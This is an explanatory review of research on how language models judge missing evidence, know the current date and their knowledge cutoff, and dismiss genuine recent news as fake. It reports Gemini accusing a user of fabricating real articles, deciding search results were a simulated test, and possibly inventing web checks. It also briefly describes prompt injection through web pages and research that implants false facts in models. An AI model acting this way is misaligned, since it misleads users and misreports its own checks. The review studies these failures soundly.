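The models were better at noticing that a complete record covered the wrong scope than that a record was partial. With no rule, Qwen answered "no" to both examples in 57% of the pairs with a partial record and 15% of those with the wrong scope. The figures were 68% and 13% for Haiku, and 98% and 54% for Gemma. This may be because the wrong scope is usually visible in the text, as with "main track" against "all tracks", while a model has to know what a digest is to realise that it is partial.

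Min and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each incorrect form. In 45–72% of them, depending on the model, it was in the description of what the evidence covered. In about a quarter, it came earlier, in the description of the question. In other cases, the model described both correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. This accounted for 26% of Qwen's errors and 31% of Haiku's, but almost none of Gemma's. What the models wrote on the forms may not match how they reached their answers.

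When Min and colleagues added reasoning to the form, accuracy on the partial records in the adversarial group fell by 30 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku, but rose by 20 for Gemma. A search might mislead a model in a similar way if it returns a news article that mentions an official register without showing the register's contents.

### Real documents

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of examples from real documents. In about half, which used the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language processing, the model had to say whether a phrase appeared in any title in two collections. It saw either all the titles in both collections, all the titles in one, or some titles from both. The table shows how often each model answered correctly with the rule and reasoning.

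| Model | Both collections in full ("no") | One collection in full ("unknown") | Some titles from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Partial lists were again the hardest, although how much harder depended on the model and the prompt. With the rule but no reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the archive, so it scored perfectly on the incomplete records and zero on the complete ones.

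The other sets used drug labels. In one, the question was whether the warnings section of atropine's label contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model saw the full section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which include a statement that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" for the Highlights 85–100% of the time. This fits the synthetic results, where the models also handled incompleteness much better when the text stated it. However, the labels differ from the archive in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that statement.

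Search tools could therefore attach a warning to their results, for instance that these are 20 pages from an incomplete index and the newest is three days old. Min and colleagues did not test this, and a warning may not be enough on its own. When the prompt contained no rule, Haiku ignored the warning in the Highlights four times out of five.

All three models are small, and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The results show that fluent models can lack this skill, but they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

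### Evidence that there is no answer

CROWN-QA gives models the evidence, but a deployed system has to find its own. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no good answer because they asked about the unknown, assumed something false or left out necessary details. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models abstained 54.7% of the time without search and 47.7% with it.

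When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, asked for clarification. With search, it found one shooting at a concert in Ohio in 2004 and named the band. Kimi K2 explained in one trial that nobody has ever established the coordinates of Atlantis, but in another it ran a search and gave coordinates in Mauritania.

How often the models abstained depended heavily on the mix of pages retrieved. The researchers had an AI model sort the pages into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. The six models in this analysis abstained 16–20% of the time when a search returned only pages that supported an answer, and 89–99% of the time when it returned only pages that indicated there was none. Pages indicating there was no answer made up only 13–22% of the search results for the unanswerable questions.

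This comparison may overstate the effect of the pages, because the researchers grouped questions by what the search happened to return. The questions with only negative pages may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. The researchers also added ten artificial documents per question that explained why the information was unavailable, and abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points. These documents may have ranked too low for the searches to find, so this result doesn't show how much negative evidence helps once a model reads it.

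Published sources rarely contradict a false claim about a recent event directly. Journalists don't report that a finance minister is still in office unless a rumour has spread widely enough for someone to debunk it. If a user invents a resignation, the search will probably return ordinary articles about the minister, and the model has to draw its conclusion from the fact that they don't mention a resignation.

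*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in older models. The paper defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this was an improvement, since retrieval also let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

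Requiring a model to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict. Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient text, partly because they had already learned the answer in training and partly because the text filled a gap in what they had learned. Relying on training is riskier for a question about this morning's news.

### Noticing what is missing

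A model has to notice an absence before it can decide what the absence means. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both overlooking omissions and reporting ones that aren't there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code.

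Finding added text was much easier than finding missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%. The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one piece of text to another. Attention can act only on text that is present, and a gap contains none. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports this explanation.

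These scores are from early-2025 models, and newer models may do much better. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a related problem in AI models that check clinical notes. Such a model can quote an invented symptom from a note but has nothing to quote when the note omits a real one. When a panel reviewed suspected errors, it confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and 6.1% of the omissions. Many of the suspected omissions may have been false alarms, or the panel may have struggled to confirm real ones.

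Placeholders can't solve this problem in practice, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing. An automated search for better prompts produced a more practical method, in which the judge lists items and checks for each one. A news agent could check a president's reported death this way by looking separately for a government statement, a news agency report and a change to the Wikipedia article.

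### Complete up to when?

These tests reveal little about recent events because they rarely vary how much time has passed. CROWN-QA includes records that cover the wrong period, but Min and colleagues give no separate results for them. AbsenceBench has no dates to reason about. *Sufficient Context* can classify a text as sufficient even if the answer it gives is wrong, so an old article that names a former chief executive would count as sufficient for answering who runs the company.

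The over-searching study left out questions about outdated information, on the assumption that search would be up to date. It also removed a question about when a character in the television series *Outer Banks* died. The original dataset labelled the question unanswerable because the character was still alive, but a later season could change that. The study did compare Wikipedia snapshots from 2018 and 2025. Using the older one lowered average accuracy on answerable questions only from 71.4% to 71.1%, which suggests that few of these questions depended on recent facts.

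A time-based version of CROWN-QA could keep the question and listed facts the same and change only the date up to which the record is complete. Suppose the question is whether any minister in the fictional country of Norland had resigned by noon on 10 June. Each record contains the same entries, and none is a resignation.

| Record | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Official register of resignations, complete up to 6 pm on 10 June | Certified-Negative |
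| The same register, complete up to 6 pm on 9 June | Unknown |
| The same register, downloaded at 6 pm on 10 June, when officials have up to two days to enter a resignation | Unknown |
| Top 20 results of a news search at 6 pm on 10 June | Unknown |

The register with the two-day delay is the hardest of these, because its download date is later than the date in the question. The register is complete only up to 6 pm on 8 June, which is the download time minus the longest possible delay. A "no" is justified only if the question asks about that time or earlier.

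However, two labels are too few for most news. If the register usually receives 90% of resignations within six hours, finding none there at 6 pm is strong evidence against a resignation at noon. If it receives only 5% that quickly, finding none is almost no evidence. "Unknown" is the correct label in both cases, but a useful answer would distinguish them. A better test would ask for a probability and check whether it falls as more time passes without a record of the event.

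Such a test could also keep the search results the same and change only the age of the claim. One user might say that a minister resigned twenty minutes ago and another that the same minister resigned three weeks ago, while the search returns the same twenty articles, none of which mentions a resignation. A model should doubt the second user much more. The models in CROWN-QA did well when the text stated its limits and badly when they had to infer them, so some versions of the test should make the model infer the index's age, for example by making the newest article four days old.

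## Do models know today's date and where their own knowledge ends?

To take a claim's age into account, a model needs to know today's date and its own knowledge cutoff. Having no memory of an alleged event is evidence against the claim only if the event would have happened before the cutoff. For anything between the cutoff and today, the model has to search, and it needs today's date to judge how strongly an empty search counts against the claim. If the alleged event is dated in the future, it can't have happened yet.

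A model that mistakes its training cutoff for today's date will think that anything after the cutoff is still in the future. Suppose its training data ends in January 2026, and someone asks in December about a minister who resigned in October. The model would place October 2026 in the future, so it might take a genuine article about the resignation for fiction. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that kind of reason for 31 refusals, and Google's Gemini has reasoned about the date in a similar way. A model can also be wrong about the cutoff itself. If it puts the cutoff too late, it will treat its ignorance of recent events as evidence that they didn't happen, and if it puts the cutoff too early, it will ignore memories it could have relied on.

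Models can't easily work out today's date or their own training cutoff. A model has no clock, so it can only guess the date from its training data unless the software around it supplies it. The cutoff is also hard to infer from that data, because people keep writing about events for years, so the last few months before the cutoff are covered less than they eventually will be.

Models are now usually released a few months after their cutoff. The cutoffs in this table come from the developers' pages: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. GPT-6 Astra's release date comes from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026), and Gemini's is the date of its entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

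| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |

These gaps are shorter than they used to be. Based on the dates in *LLMLagBench*, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out ten months after its cutoff, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B came out thirteen months after its cutoff.

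People keep using a model long after its release. Anthropic says it won't retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the model's training data will be at least 14 months old. If a model comes out four months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following year, the average question reaches it ten months after the cutoff. A model with no other information about the date should therefore assume that most of a year has passed since its cutoff.

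### The year a model states and the year it implies

Language models seem to encode two separate notions of the current year, one reflected in their choice of verb tense and the other in their answers when asked directly (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*).

For the tense test, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and checked which verb it predicted next. "Was" or "were" implies that 1960 is in the past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is in the present or future. They repeated this for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The implied current year is the first one for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

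They ran the test on 13 base models, which haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The implied year missed the end of the training data by an average of ten months. An older method, which measures how well a model predicts text from different dates, missed by 2.7 years. The implied year was too early for eight models, exactly right for four and a year late for one. When the researchers added months to the prompt, the average error fell to nine months, and more than half of that came from a single model that was five years off.

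A ten-month error is small for a method that uses only verbs, but it is longer than any gap at release in the table above. A model with the right year could therefore still be unable to determine whether an event came before or after its cutoff.

The implied year comes from the model's training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. These models are trained first on a large general collection of web text, then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. After the second stage, the implied year had moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. A simple count of which years and tenses appear in the same sentence gave 2017 for the first stage's data and 2023 for the second's.

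The direct test used ten prompts, such as one asking the model to write a story about the current year and begin it with the year. Before chatbot training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first round of chatbot training, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in that round's training examples.

The researchers tested whether those examples caused the answer by altering them and retraining the model. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to all the years, it answered 2223. So chatbot training taught the model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the examples largely determined that answer.

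The two notions also work differently inside the model. When the researchers replaced part of the larger OLMo 2 model's internal activity for one year with its activity for another, the predicted tense changed to match. They found no such consistent location for the directly stated year, as the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

They then tried to move both years to a new target, using versions of the smaller model.

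| Method | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Target year in the prompt, after training with such prompts | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% |
| Target year in the prompt, without that training | Correct for 50.7% | Correct for 1.4% |
| Chatbot training on examples with shifted years | Within one year for all eight targets | Correct for one of eight |
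| Editing the model's weights to change the stated year | Correct for all eight | Wrong by at least five years for all eight |
| Editing the weights to change the tenses | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

Other models showed the same split, though not always as sharply. With a target year in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time, but the 9B model's tenses matched only 1.1% of the time and the 27B model's 53%. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the right year for only 30% of the targets.

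The 1.7% success rate makes prompting look worse than it would be in practice. The 351 target years ran from 1900 to 2250, while a real chatbot needs to shift its assumed date by only a year or two. The model's implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only the 12 targets in that range could have matched. A rate of 1.7% is six targets, so the prompt worked for half of the years in that range, which is close to the training data.

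The tense test also doesn't show how a model will treat news. A model might tend to write "In 2026 there will be" and still treat an article about a 2026 event as true. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test this. Their results do show that asking a chatbot for the date is a poor check on whether it uses that date in the rest of its answer. A developer who puts the date in the prompt should also test whether the model accepts real reports dated after its cutoff.

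### Date arithmetic is a different skill

Earlier tests of how models handle time mostly measured abilities other than knowing today's date or where their own knowledge ends. RealTime QA (2022) asked questions from weekly news quizzes. FreshQA (2023) asked questions whose answers change at different speeds, as well as some with false premises. Both mainly tested whether a system could find current facts. Test of Time (2025) used invented timelines and date calculations to test reasoning without relying on what a model remembers. All three predate the models of late 2026, so their original scores are mainly of historical interest.

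A model can be perfect at date arithmetic and still fail to account for the age of its information. To calculate the months between 30 April and 5 December 2026, it only has to subtract one date from the other. When a user asks who runs a company, the model has to identify unprompted that this calculation is relevant, and it needs both today's date and the date its training data ends. If its data ends on 30 April and it assumes that is also today's date, it will subtract correctly but find that no time has passed, even if today is 5 December.

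### Where does a model's knowledge end?

A model's knowledge doesn't end cleanly at a single cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* tests where it ends with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and a statistical method then looks for dates where the scores suddenly fall. Some models have several of these drops, and the table gives the date of the last.

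| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Last sudden fall in scores | Questions refused after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 | 77% |
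| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Most of these models gave a cutoff earlier than their real one. GPT-OSS-120B was off by two years. It answered September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Several other models in the test gave the same date. They may have learned it from the many web pages that quote ChatGPT describing itself.

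A model that puts its cutoff too early isn't necessarily cautious about later events. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two-thirds of the questions on events after the point where its scores fell, even though those events came two years or more after its stated cutoff. Its average score on these questions was 0.19 out of 2. The stated cutoff seems to have had little to do with whether the model answered.

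The refusal rates probably make the models look better than they are, because the prompt told them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. Ordinary users rarely add such instructions. Refusing to supply a detail is also easier than judging a claim. *LLMLagBench* gives a hypothetical example of an answer that the scoring might wrongly reward. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model replies that he "is still alive as of 2025". Foreman died in March 2025, so the reply would be a false denial.

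A model's knowledge can also become sparse long before its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It refused to answer nearly half of the questions from the middle period. Its failure to recall a 2024 event was therefore weaker evidence that the event hadn't happened than its stated cutoff of January 2025 would suggest.

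*LLMLagBench* suggests that earlier falls like this one reflect separate phases of training. That may be true of some models, but at least eleven models from nine companies show their first fall in the same two weeks of February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point. A change in the questions could explain the shared timing, for example if those from late February onwards happened to be harder, or a change in the web data that the companies share could explain it.

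### How reliable are stated cutoffs?

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes a training data cutoff, when the data ends, from a reliable knowledge cutoff, though the two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects, which it doesn't list, may stop at January 2025. In early December 2026, the model's knowledge of those subjects could have been 22 months out of date instead of eight. *LLMLagBench* also found that the company AI21 gave two cutoffs for one model, March and August 2024, in different sources.

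A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes stated cutoffs as "more of a guideline than a guarantee". The researchers asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met China's President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November.

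As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, the model could have guessed the date rather than learned it in training, because the press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October. If it had learned the date, its first reply denied an event that it had some record of, because the event fell after the date it took to be its cutoff. That record may have come from the human feedback that companies collect for chatbot training after the main training data ends.

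The release date is a firmer limit, since a model can't have learned anything after its developer stopped changing it. The developer can still add later news through the prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

### Do models know what they know?

People who test AI on financial forecasting care about where a model's knowledge ends because a "forecast" of a share price proves nothing if the model already knows what happened to it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can say which outcomes they know. The test used 2,226 American facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

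The researchers wrote several multiple-choice questions about each fact. The first asked for the value, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. Another listed each possible value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out the economic figures and share prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% of the remaining questions right.

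| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct answers on facts it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

The stronger models claimed to know less than they did, and the two small Qwen models claimed to know far more. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the last two include easier facts that the first leaves out. But GPT-5 also understated its knowledge when only harder facts were counted. It said it didn't know 46% of the harder facts from the period it knew about, yet it got three-quarters of that 46% right.

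GPT-5 got 59% of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5%. Part of this gap may be justified, because picking the right price from four options takes only a rough memory of it, while "I know this value" suggests an exact one. A person who vaguely remembered that Intel's shares cost about $55 in January 2021 might also call the answer a guess.

For judging claims about recent events, the point where a model stops saying it knows things matters more. GPT-5 did well on this measure. Its accuracy and how often it said it knew a fact both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024, and it said it knew none of the 231 harder facts from after that point. Llama 3.3 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, and it kept saying it knew things until early 2023, seven quarters later.

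A model with Llama's pattern would give too much weight to having no memory of an event. Suppose a user asks it whether a claimed interest rate decision from early 2022 took place, and the claim starts with a probability of 50%. If the model assumes it would remember nine in ten such decisions, finding no memory of this one would lower the probability to 9%. But if it remembers none of them, the probability should stay at 50%.

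The date a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. *LLMLagBench* found that Llama 3.3's performance on news questions last dropped suddenly in September 2023. Qian and colleagues found that its knowledge of financial figures ended more than two years earlier. The exact quarter also depends on how they define the end. With a different threshold, the gap between GPT-4o's actual and claimed cutoffs grew from one quarter to six, although Llama's stayed at six or seven.

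Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume that it was the end of the month before each outcome and to answer as they would have then. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, while its accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%. The drop in claims is unsurprising, because the instruction asked the models to play a part. But as with the verb tenses, the change in what the model said about time didn't fully carry over to its answers, which still used knowledge that it now denied having.

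### Does fact-checking get worse after the cutoff?

If models have no information about events after their cutoffs, they should be worse at checking claims about those events. Two studies from 2025 have conflicting results on whether they are.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models could label claims as true, false or unknown without searching. All seven did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's score fell from 70% to 49%, and the share of claims it labelled unknown rose from 8% to 29%. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven, fell from 73% to 64%.

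*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) used 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had already judged. Most models were more accurate on claims from after their cutoff than on claims from before it. GPT-4o was right on 73% of claims from before its cutoff and 80% of claims from after it, and GPT-3.5 on 66% and 80%. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models was about five points more accurate on the later claims, while the larger was right on around 55% of both sets.

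Part of the disagreement could come from how the studies score the models. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so most of the claims they judge may be false. Saju and colleagues also counted "partly false" and "misleading" claims as false. If 80% of the claims after the cutoff were false, a model that called everything false would be right about 80% of them without knowing anything.

Yang and colleagues used two measures that don't reward this. The macro F1 score, which is the percentage given above, rates a model separately on true and false claims and averages the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. Here is how two imaginary models would score on 80 false claims and 20 true ones:

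| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every claim false | 80% | 44% | 0 |
| Gets 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones right | 70% | 64% | 0.33 |

The second model is more useful, but the first has higher accuracy. On claims from 2025, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 49% and a correlation of −0.02. A model that denied nearly everything or guessed at random would get similar results. A model could therefore do badly on Yang and colleagues' measures and still reach 80% accuracy on a set of mostly false claims.

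This explanation is plausible but unproven. Neither study reports how many true and false claims came from before and after the cutoff, or how often the models rejected the true ones. Saju and colleagues also cite some evidence against it, an earlier test of ChatGPT on more than 12,000 political claims in which it did better on true claims than on false ones. But that result doesn't separate claims from before and after the cutoff, so the model might still have denied the newer ones.

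Other factors could also have raised the later scores. Saju and colleagues took claims up to 2020 from one collection and later claims from another. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so the claims from before and after it came largely from different sources, and the later ones may have been easier. The researchers also suggest that models may judge claims by their style, since a model can label an outlandish claim false without knowing anything about the event.

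Because some claims made after a model's cutoff were about older events, the researchers collected 3,033 newer claims and, for each model, picked out those about events it couldn't have known about. GPT-4o was right on 83.5% of these, so claims about old events don't explain its high score.

But the 83.5% figure leaves out the claims on which GPT-4o gave no verdict. It judged only 917 of 1,970, so it was right on about 39% of the full set. Since the model chose which claims to judge, it may have picked the ones that sounded most obviously false. That is sensible, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how the model would handle an arbitrary piece of recent news.

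A fairer test would use equal numbers of true and false claims about events after the cutoff, and report false denials, false acceptances and abstentions separately. A model that called everything false would then have 50% accuracy and a 100% false denial rate.

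## What happens when a model takes real news for fiction?

A model that has the date wrong can reject genuine news even after reading it. On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, which it didn't accept. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his account on X, in which Gemini "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, Gemini replied that he had made them with generative AI, and it listed "dead giveaways", or supposed signs of fakery, in real Wikipedia entries. Google released the model the next day, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025).

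Karpathy then realised that Google Search was switched off. Once he turned it on, Gemini ran a search, accepted the date and apologised. It explained that it had been convinced it was in the past because its training data ended in 2024. This is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own mistake may not identify the real cause.

Gemini had some reason to give more weight to search results than to a user's articles, since a user can forge an article more easily than a whole set of search results. But someone with many articles dated 2025 is much more likely to be living in 2025 than to have forged them all as a joke.

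Earlier Gemini models behaved the same way. One user complained in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2 models either treated 2025 as the future or took anything newer than their training data for a mistake.

### With search switched on

Search fixed the problem for Karpathy, but it doesn't always work. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes several queries from February 2026, all with search on. When asked who leads the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in its displayed reasoning, it treated the search results as suspicious because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it took GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 for speculation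 about the future. When asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it.

Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable. It treated the search results as describing a hypothetical world, and the right answer in that world was also right in the real one. Someone who read only the answers would not have noticed anything wrong.

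But this approach can easily go wrong. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini assumed that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were current news. A model that acted on that assumption could report its predictions as real events. The post is one user's selection of examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Telling the model the date doesn't always solve the problem. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user reported that Gemini mistook a 2026 date in a picture of a log for a bug, and someone suggested putting the current date in the prompt. But the prompt for the Charlie Kirk query gave the date, 12 February 2026, and Gemini took this as further evidence of a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments on verb tenses also suggest that a model can state the date in its prompt without fully treating it as the present.

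A model can cite web access in support of the wrong date. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, Gemini 2.5 wrote that it had checked the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and a time website, and that the date was 20 June 2024. It also cited as evidence its failure to open a link to an NPR article with a later date. The tool may have returned old pages, or the model may have made up the checks. The failure was very weak evidence that the article came from the future, since a blocked or broken link would also fail to open.

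### Why surprise is weak evidence of fabrication

Gemini seems to have reasoned that news this unfamiliar was probably fake. The strength of that inference depends on how often real news would be just as unfamiliar.

Suppose a model reads a page about current politics and finds major news it has never seen. If the page is fabricated, the chance that it contains such news is perhaps 90%. If the page is genuine and the model's training data ended a week ago, the chance might be 3%. The likelihood ratio in favour of fabrication is then 0.9 / 0.03, or 30. If one in 100 pages about current politics is fabricated, the probability that this one is fabricated rises from 1% to 23%.

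If a model's training data ended a year ago, almost every genuine page about current politics will contain something unfamiliar to it. If the chance of this is 90%, the same as for a fabricated page, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of fabrication stays at 1%. A model that is a year out of date but assumes only a week has passed will treat ordinary news as strong evidence of a hoax.

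The inference fails whatever we assume about forgers. Even if every fabricated page contained unfamiliar news, the ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The same limit applies when a model suspects that the whole situation is a test. If it starts with a 20% probability that it is in a test with invented search results, unfamiliar news can raise that to 22% at most.

When a model has the wrong date, more genuine evidence can make it more confident in its mistake. If it reads three unfamiliar pages and treats them as independent, multiplying the odds of fabrication by 30 for each page, its estimated probability of fabrication rises from 1% to 99.6%. This may be why Karpathy's extra articles didn't help. But the pages aren't independent, because a single error about the date makes all of them look strange.

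Separate forgeries also can't easily explain agreement between unrelated outlets. Either time has passed since the model's training data ends, or someone has invented everything the model can see. The first is the better default, because people almost always use a model after its knowledge cutoff.

Given its training cutoff, a model can estimate how much surprising news it has missed. *ECP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models promote films and other entertainment, collected the cutoffs that developers disclose, including January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. In early December 2026, the two models were therefore about 22 and 11 months out of date. Suppose that each month brings one headline event that the model would have rated less than 1% likely in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have missed about 22 such events. If it rejected every report of an event it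 rated less than 1% likely, it would reject reports of all 22.

An event's improbability still matters. A report from a reliable outlet can outweigh it, as in the earlier example of a head of state's death, but an anonymous video often can't. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and such a video would appear 50% of the time if the event happened and 1% of the time if it didn't. The video raises the probability to only about 5%.

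*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* has an example of each kind of judgement. A model labelled a genuine video of a construction accident fake because it considered an impalement on a steel bar "highly improbable". That is a poor reason, since freak accidents happen and people share videos of them because they are unusual. Another video claimed that an asteroid had struck the moon. The model correctly called it fake, partly because the images looked computer-generated and partly because such an event would have been major news around the world. The absence of other reports is strong evidence against an asteroid strike on the moon, which would leave many other traces, but weak evidence against a construction accident, which might leave only the video.

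### The case for suspicion

Models do need to be suspicious of some of what they read. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had written about the claims.

A model can use background knowledge to spot some false claims about events it has never heard of. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model about 20 events and kept the eight that it had no reliable knowledge of. They used AI to generate 800 false claims about those events, then asked the model to judge each claim and name the basis for its verdict. The main experiment used 240 of these claims, drawn at random from each event and method of generation. The model cited general knowledge for 122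 of them, such as that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips, and no reliable basis for 108. These labels are the model's own, but they suggest that background knowledge is enough to judge about half of such claims and that most of the others need outside evidence.

Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI agent that reads them, an attack called prompt injection. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists several defences, including classifiers that look for such instructions and software that removes suspicious links. A model should distrust a page that tells it to forward the user's email, but it can refuse that instruction and still believe what the page reports about an election. Training a model to resist injection may also make it distrust ordinary news, though Google's report doesn't test this.

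Some training methods use invented events. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a stated cutoff of December 2035 and has an AI write questions about made-up events, roughly half of them from 2036 or later. The training then favours answers that decline because the event is after the cutoff, and disfavours answers that affirm the event and add made-up details. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to reason as if the date were earlier. An AI critic marks an answer wrong if it describes a later event as having happened, even when the event is real. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts in models to measure how firmly the models believe them.

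Such training could mistakenly teach a model that any event after its cutoff is invented. Neither of the first two methods is meant to teach that. One teaches the model to abstain when it has no record of an event, and the other applies only when the prompt sets a date. There is also no evidence that Google trained Gemini with either method.

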